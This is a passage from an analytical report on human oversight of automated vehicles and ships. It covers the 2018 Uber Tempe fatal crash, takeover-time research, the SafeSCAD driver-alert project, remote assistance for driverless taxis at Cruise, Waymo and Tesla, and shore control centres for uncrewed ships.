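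Habli, one of the three reviewers, co-wrote the 2022 safety study, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. He and his colleagues made a similar point in 2020, writing that nobody can assure such a system in isolation because it now includes the clinician.

Some of the missing evidence could come from hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the software in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", where it processes real patients' data but staff on duty do not see the results. This is a safe way to compare the software's recommendations with doctors' decisions, but it cannot show how staff would respond to the recommendations. For the next stage, MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a plan to run the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Researchers could observe how long doctors take to check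 a recommendation and what happens when a nurse disagrees with it.

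## The safety driver in automated cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and takeover research

The operator of an automated test car may have only two seconds to decide whether to take over. On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if the software failed.

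The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to find their causes and leaves legal blame to the courts. Its investigators had the car's sensor data and a video of Vasquez, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact account of how both the software and the operator failed to respond in time.

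### From first detection to impact

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The car was on its second lap of a mapped test route, travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
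| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car is 107 metres away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car is 74 metres away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
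| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Software holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked Herzberg all the way across the road, but whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.2 seconds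 before impact.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber therefore relied on operators to deal with a hazard that it expected and that its software handled badly.

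### The delay built into braking

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that were not there. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was expected to take over without an alert.

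If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The worry about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

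A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the one-second delay, with the software braking from 1.2 seconds before impact within its own limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. The software limited how fast braking could build up, which left too little time for it to take effect. The car itself could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in 21 metres. It had about 22 metres, so immediate full braking might have stopped it just short of her, or at least made the impact much slower.

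The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its braking system on, varying Herzberg's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

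Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But in a closed-course test, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take precedence, so engineers could solve the conflict once the company made it a priority.

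### What the operator was doing

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that the safety driver, Vasquez, was distracted by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, where operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no interaction just before the crash.

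Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later argued in *Demand For Dismissal* that she was only listening to the show, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters. This conflicts with Vasquez's first statement to the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. However, a streaming record proves only that the show was playing, and the phone in the console was out of the camera's view.

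The dispute affects how much blame Vasquez deserves, but it matters less to a safety case that relies on the operator to watch the road, because she was looking away in both accounts. If the lawyers are right, Uber's instructions helped undermine its main safeguard.

### How Uber had organised the work

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. The change removed a second observer, whose presence also reminded the driver to watch the road, and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away.

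Uber had a rule against using phones. On her way out of the garage that night, Vasquez passed a poster of a driver staring at a phone with the words "It Can Wait", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The company also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

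Even with these rare checks, Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody can estimate the true rate of phone use from these cases, because Uber kept no record of checks that found no phone use. But the company had good evidence before the crash that some operators broke the rule.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. Arizona did not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require one, including measures against operator inattention.

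When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the weak oversight, but it did not measure whether they kept operators' eyes on the road.

### Who was prosecuted

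The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county's prosecutor to decide on charges. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but did not explain why. She returned the question of charging Vasquez to Maricopa and recommended that an expert analyze what someone in the driver's seat would have seen, because the collision video probably did not show this accurately.

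In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could become a misdemeanour, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

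Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

### Whether the operator took the blame for the system

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident. This happens when people hold the nearest human responsible for something that person had little power to control.

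Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Anything that went wrong after the handover could therefore count only as the pilots' failure, even though years of flying with automation may have left them poorly prepared.

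The software in the Tempe crash also worked as Uber's engineers had designed it to when it held back the brakes and sounded its late alert. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator could face charges. Before prosecutors had charged anyone, Elish wrote that she expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones. The operator was the only person convicted.

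Elish's concept concerns people with limited control, so it fits Vasquez less well than the Air France pilots. They were trying to save their aircraft in a confusing emergency, whereas Vasquez was looking away from the road she was there to watch. She had completed three weeks of training and could have taken control at once by touching the brake or the wheel. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

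Visual Expert, a site on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automated cars and then naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, since Vasquez could have watched the road that night even if Uber was wrong to rely on hundreds of operators doing so on every shift. But it is harder to justify ranking her lapse as the cause and the company's failures as only contributing factors, because each made the other more dangerous.

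A more careful operator would have made the crash much less likely that night, but the company shares responsibility. The 18 known violations suggest that replacing one employee would not have removed the risk, whereas a second person in the car or a working emergency brake would have reduced it whoever was driving. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent and dropped the second operator because the tests were going so well.

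Punishing the operator is a weak safety measure, though it may be fair. Uber had already dismissed people for using phones, and others still used them.

### How much time a driver would have needed

Takeover time usually means the interval between a request to take control and the driver's first steering or braking. The Tempe data include one ordinary takeover, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging and Vasquez took control three seconds later. A car at 45 mph travels 60 metres in that time.

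In the Tempe crash, Vasquez turned the wheel about one second after looking up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that. Slow reactions do not seem to have been the main problem, since she had only one second left when she looked up. These timings come from one driver on one night, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general.

The speeds and distances give an estimate of how long a driver could have waited before braking fully and still stopped in time. The estimates below assume that the brakes reach full force immediately, so the real times would be slightly shorter.

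| Moment | Distance from the point of impact | Time available before full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Software first detects Herzberg | 107 metres | About 4.2 seconds |
| Car comes out of a bend onto the straight | 74 metres | About 2.6 seconds |
| Volvo's collision warning would have sounded | 50 metres | About 1.4 seconds |
| Software recognises the emergency | 22 metres | About 0.1 seconds |

The NTSB gives stricter limits of 3.5 seconds from the first detection and 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight. It appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. Either calculation leaves an attentive driver enough time to stop.

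A driver who took three seconds to respond, as Vasquez did to the earlier alert, could have stopped only if the alert had come at or soon after the first detection. At that point the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. Alerting the driver to every such object would produce constant false alarms and risk alert fatigue, but delaying the alert until the software is certain may leave any driver too little time to respond.

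Several conditions could reduce the time a driver has to respond or slow the response. Even an attentive driver could have lost 1.7 seconds in the bend, because people in a bend tend to look along their own lane and Herzberg was still outside it. A driver who gets no alert also has to notice the danger before responding to it. Research cited by the NTSB found that people detect failures less reliably when automation seldom fails, so a driver on a 74th uneventful lap may do worse than one on the first.

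As with the sepsis simulation, a short experiment is unlikely to capture this last effect, so the takeover times it measures may be too short to use in a safety case. Designing for the average time may also leave half of all drivers without enough time to respond. A developer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take in actual working conditions, and what the car does if they don't respond at all.

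The car's SAE level does not determine what the operator has to do. The NTSB describes Uber's system as intended for level 4, while the *Arizona State Law Journal* article calls it level 3. In practice, Vasquez had to supervise it as a driver does at level 2.

### SafeSCAD

The York demonstrator SafeSCAD dealt with the time before a takeover. If a car could estimate how long its driver would need to respond, it could warn an inattentive driver before it needed help. Researchers at the University of Virginia led the project, with partners at Carnegie Mellon and York, according to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*.

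The system was designed for level 3 cars approaching conditions outside their operational design domain. According to the University of Toronto, a camera tracked the driver's eyes, and wearable sensors measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. A neural network combined these signals with data from the car to predict how quickly the driver would respond to a takeover request. Ordinary software then determined whether to alert the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration.

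The network could wrongly predict that an alert driver will be slow, which would cause an unnecessary warning. Predicting that a distracted driver will be quick is much more dangerous, because the driver then gets no warning when one is needed.

Calinescu's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes DeepDECS, a method for handling uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. During development, engineers use verification methods to measure this uncertainty, then generate control software that allows for it. While the car is driving, a further check estimates how reliable each new prediction is. The control software acts on predictions estimated to be reliable and responds cautiously to the rest.

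Suppose the car will leave its operating domain in ten seconds and the network predicts that the driver needs three seconds to take over. If the prediction passes the check, the car can wait before warning the driver. If it fails, perhaps because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, the control software can treat the driver as inattentive and give the warning immediately.

This is a better argument than a single accuracy score because it includes a plan for predictions that may be wrong. But it only limits the network's errors. The analysis depends on the data the team collected, and mathematics cannot show that a driver who was attentive in a simulator will have the same heart rate and eye movements after three hours on a motorway.

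The team tested the complete system in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*. This proof of concept supports the claim that the sensors, network and alerts can work together. A carmaker would need much more evidence to claim that the system prevents crashes. It would especially need to know whether drivers still respond to the alerts after months of use and whether some watch the road less because they trust the car to warn them.

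Comparing SafeSCAD with a simpler system would also be useful. Uber's new cameras sounded a chime whenever the operator looked away for several seconds, which doesn't require predicting takeover time. SafeSCAD might do better with a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. If it did no better, a carmaker would have little reason to add wearable sensors and a network that is hard to verify.

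SafeSCAD would have helped in Tempe only by getting Vasquez to look up earlier. It could not have alerted her to Herzberg, because the car did not detect that the driver needed to intervene until 1.2 seconds before impact. A system that prepares drivers for takeover requests still depends on the car issuing them in time.

The project also did not address the employer's role. Uber had a camera on Vasquez for the whole drive but had assigned nobody to watch the video. A company that used SafeSCAD would have to decide how long a shift should last, whether operators should answer messages while driving, and what to do about someone who triggers an alert every few minutes. The University of Toronto suggests that the system could benefit from social, legal and ethical requirements beyond those in the original project.

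## Remote operators of driverless taxis

Once a company removes the safety driver from a car, anyone who helps the car must do so remotely. In Tempe, Vasquez could have taken control by touching the brake. A remote operator depends on a data link, may never have visited the street, and may have dozens of other cars to help.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), answered by letter. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), they all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

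### Advice, supervision and driving

People can help a driverless car from a distance in three ways.

- **Remote assistance:** a person gives the car information or advice, such as a path around a parked lorry. The car's software does the driving and can decline the advice.
- **Remote supervision:** a person watches one or more cars continuously and has to notice danger and step in.
- **Remote driving:** a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the data link.

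The evidence a safety case needs depends on whether remote staff advise the taxi, supervise it or drive it. If they only advise, the company has to show that a wrong or late answer will not cause a crash. If they supervise, it has to show that they stay alert, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long. Remote driving also needs a fast, reliable connection and a good enough view of the road.

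The table shows what the companies let their staff do and the one-way signal delays, in milliseconds (ms), that they reported to Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise when the car requests it | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and advise on request | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
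| Nuro | Give limited input that the software can override | 200 ms |
| Motional | Review planned paths | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Aurora | Advise only | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive | Not given |

Zoox comes closest to remote supervision, but its staff get involved only when the software requests help. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although the company says nobody has used it outside training.

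Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive its cars remotely on the road. They can take control at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Delay therefore matters more for Tesla than for the other companies, but Tesla did not disclose its figure.

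A delay of a fraction of a second matters much less for advice, because a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The bigger risk is a wrong answer. All seven companies told Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator gave it incorrect information.

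The software can reject a remote operator's advice when it conflicts with something the car has detected, such as a path that leads into a cyclist. It is less likely to catch a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself, which is when it most needs help. A safety case should therefore include the operator's error rate in the car's own, at least for questions like whether a school bus is letting children off.

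### The Cruise crash in October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

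The car began to pull over within seconds, without a command from a remote operator and before anyone could have worked out what had happened. The first videos Cruise's staff received ended before the dragging.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Waymo's letter describes a similar design, in which the car alerts staff to a possible collision and pulls over whether or not they confirm it. The letter does not explain how the car would check that nobody is underneath.

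Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, although employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the officials.

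Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

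Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software error by changing how they respond to a collision. The false report is harder to address in a safety case, because regulators learn about most incidents from the company involved. Evidence from a car's record on the road therefore depends on how honestly that company reports.

### The San Francisco power cut

The Cruise car should have waited for somebody to check before it moved, but two years later Waymo's cars caused problems in the same city by waiting.

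On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

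Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable problems |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the taxi service and speeds up the recall |

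Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 pm they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so many must have stopped more than once. The 1,593 stops also include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it.

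SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the software and staffing failed together. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. At a dark traffic signal, however, a car that had asked for confirmation stayed where it was until it got an answer, so the answer worked as permission,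 although Waymo calls it advice.

The check probably made sense when the fleet was small. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* argues that each tenfold increase in a fleet turns some quirks into real problems. One car that hesitates at a traffic light that has lost power is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so on the same evening can block a city's streets.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative refused to tell the commission the number of stops in January, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, the company still would not say how many remote operators it had for each car.

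### Why staffing for average demand fails

Demand for remote help can quickly outgrow the team that provides it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 cars and each car makes a request every two hours that takes one minute to answer. The fleet then makes about 8.3 requests a minute, which keeps about eight people busy at any moment. If each car makes a request every six minutes instead, the fleet makes about 167 requests a minute and keeps about 167 people busy.

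A manager who looked only at normal days might decide that 20 operators were enough. If the cars request help independently, busy moments in one part of the city will usually coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random arrivals, the company would need more than 20 operators less than 0.02% of the time.

That calculation fails when a power cut gives every car the same problem at once. Twenty operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so if all 1,000 cars need help, each gets an answer about once every 50 minutes. After each answer, a car drives for six minutes, requests help again and waits about 43 minutes before an operator starts on its request. At any moment, about 880 cars are standing in the street.

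Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which Waymo will not disclose. In November 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that his company's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. At that rate, 3,000 cars would keep 60 to 120 assistants busy. But Waymo's cars may need much less help than Cruise's did, and its assistants usually take only seconds to answer.

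Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an alert. Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the March hearing its representative could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

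These are sensible fixes for another power cut, but other events could affect many cars at once. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, mentions gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 that left Waymo cars needing a tow. An earthquake could block roads and damage the mobile network, and adding remote operators would not help if they could not connect to the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should require proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

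A company could start with a drill in which several hundred simulated cars request help at once while staff posing as fire dispatchers call the hotline, and measure how long the cars and the callers wait. The results would be far better evidence for a safety case than an average response time from an ordinary month.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Letting remote staff drive the car, as Tesla does, avoids one weakness of only giving it advice. San Francisco firefighters told the city hearing that Waymo's remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. Tesla argues that a remote driver can move the car promptly, without waiting for anyone to reach it, but there is a risk that the remote driver will hit something.

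Tesla has reported several such collisions to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes or summarises the company's accounts of three of them.

- In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward. A remote operator took over, turned left, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 a remote operator in the same city took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
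- In May 2026 a remote operator in Houston was getting a car out of a dead-end street, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

By November there had been five crashes under remote driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary on the NHTSA data. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Motorhead found no such crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is unsurprising because neither company lets its staff drive remotely.

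Crash reports cover only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in one is true by definition. Five collisions would be alarming in 100 remote drives and much less so in 100,000, but Tesla has not disclosed the number of drives, so the collision rate cannot be calculated from the reports. In the reported crashes, remote drivers hit fixed objects at very low speeds, perhaps because they cannot see enough around the car.

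The 10 mph limit is a real safeguard, because a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The limit protects passengers well, but it gives much less protection to a small child standing where the cameras have a poor view.

For most of the first year, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have identified these crashes. Tesla kept its written accounts confidential until May 2026, arguing that publishing them would harm it financially. In two of the five reports, the field for the type of driver does not mention a remote operator. All five list the automated system as engaged, so a researcher who relied on the system's listed status would blame the software for a person's mistake.

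Remote driving may become more important to Tesla. In September 2026 it began a taxi service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If one stops in front of a fire station, a firefighter cannot simply get in and drive it away.

### What companies have to show about their remote staff

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, though Zoox must meet training and reporting requirements under the federal exemption for its unusual vehicles. Markey plans a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

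California has stricter requirements. Zoox cites a state rule on training remote operators, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, a state law described by KQED has also required companies to run a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds, far less than the 53 minutes one dispatcher spent on hold.

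The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) used to require counts of collisions but no detailed information about cars that stopped and failed to move. A 2024 decision defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes from which the car cannot continue without outside help. Regulators can now see some of what happens when remote staff respond too slowly.

These Californian requirements do not set a minimum number of staff, a maximum delay or a location. About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them in local US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Neither side has published error rates for the two groups, which would be the best way to settle the argument.

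The 30-second rule may be more useful than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, because the company has to meet the time limit however many people call. A fixed ratio can provide enough staff on an ordinary day but too few in a power cut. But the rule covers calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars.

Texas introduced licensing and required emergency response plans in 2026 after driverless taxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These requirements alone would not reveal a shortage of remote staff, because a plan can include a number for fire crews to call without showing that enough people will answer it.

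The UK government grants permits for driverless passenger services, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London. As of October 2026, Transport for London had not published guidance on how it would decide, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants that guidance to require clear plans for working with the emergency services. It is not yet settled what a company must show London about the number, training or location of its remote staff.

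Companies can also seek outside checks. In 2025 the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including its training, and confirmed that it followed an industry consortium's best-practice document. Aurora says it led the work on that document. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its procedures, but those procedures did not prevent the backlog in December.

The letters to Markey describe many other precautions. Tesla's remote operators typically work 7.5 active hours per shift, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo retests its assistants every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. It also judges them partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage hasty answers. As with the operator's manual in the warehouse, a safety case would need evidence of how people perform under these policies, especially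 at the end of a long night shift.

### Crash rates and Koopman's objection

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If this is right, the benefit is large, and the figure is much stronger evidence than a few notable incidents.

The result depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Researchers at Hunter College in New York calculated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford. This comparison is also imperfect, because drivers in New York face different roads and speeds from those in Waymo's cities.

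Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated, partly because studies of this kind often ignore the role of remote operators. Remote staff helped the cars, so the crash rate reflects the performance of both. A company using this rate in a safety case for a fleet with fewer remote staff per car would need to show that the extra staff in the original fleet had not been preventing crashes.

Waymo's best reply is that its remote assistants do not help avoid imminent collisions. The software has to brake and swerve by itself because a person takes seconds to answer. But an assistant could still prevent a crash by acting earlier, for example by directing the car away from a flooded street or a confusing construction site.

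Even if remote staff had prevented half of the serious crashes that Waymo's software would otherwise have had, the cars would have had twice as many without them, which is still 80% fewer than the human drivers in Waymo's comparison. The objection is therefore a weak argument that Waymo's service has been more dangerous than human driving, but a much stronger reason not to assume that the crash rate will stay the same as the fleet grows faster than the staff.

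Crash rates also leave out harm that a stationary car can cause. If a patient dies because a stalled taxi delayed an ambulance, the death won't appear in a comparison of collisions. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes lower rates of severe harm as only a starting point for safety, and lists blocking fire trucks among the other problems.

Koopman adds that Waymo's results would not apply to other companies even if they were correct. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's taxis in Austin crashed once every 57,000 miles up to mid-January, while Tesla's own figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The real difference is probably smaller, because other road users caused many of Tesla's crashes and companies have to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers may not. Motorhead later counted 43 reported crashes involving Tesla's taxis,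 five of them with a remote driver in control. Better driving software would have prevented those five only if it had kept the cars from needing a remote driver.

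## Ships supervised from shore

A driverless taxi that loses its connection can usually stop and wait for help, but a cargo ship takes far longer to stop, then drifts with the wind and current, and may be hours from the nearest help. Ships without a crew are still rare, but successful trials are becoming more common, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The IMO adopted the first global safety code for such ships in May 2026.

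### Inside a shore control centre

A shore control centre receives camera pictures, radar and engine data from a ship, and its operators can send commands back. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) says their work ranges from passive monitoring to direct remote control, and can include giving instructions to an entire fleet. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has proposed separate roles for navigators and engineers. Navigators would plan and monitor the voyages of a fleet and intervene when a ship deviates, while engineers would monitor the technical systems.

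These operators depend on people they may never meet. Preston and colleagues point out that an autonomous ship needs ports, docking, maintenance and navigational services. Suppose a technician replaces a camera in port and leaves it pointing five degrees off. An officer on the bridge would soon notice that the picture did not match the view from the window. An operator 300 miles away could not make that comparison, and might notice the error only if the picture did not match the radar.

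### Several ships and no bridge

An officer on a bridge feels the hull roll, hears the engine change and sees the weather coming. Operators ashore lose these cues. A display can show them that a ship is rolling 20 degrees, but they have to look at it and know what the figure means for that ship and its cargo.

Shore operators may also have very little to do. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. Once the automation is mature, the operator may intervene so seldom that skills and "ship sense" fade. Bainbridge described a similar loss among plant operators, but they had only one plant to understand. A shore operator who gets an alarm must first work out which ship it concerns, where that ship is going and what is around it.

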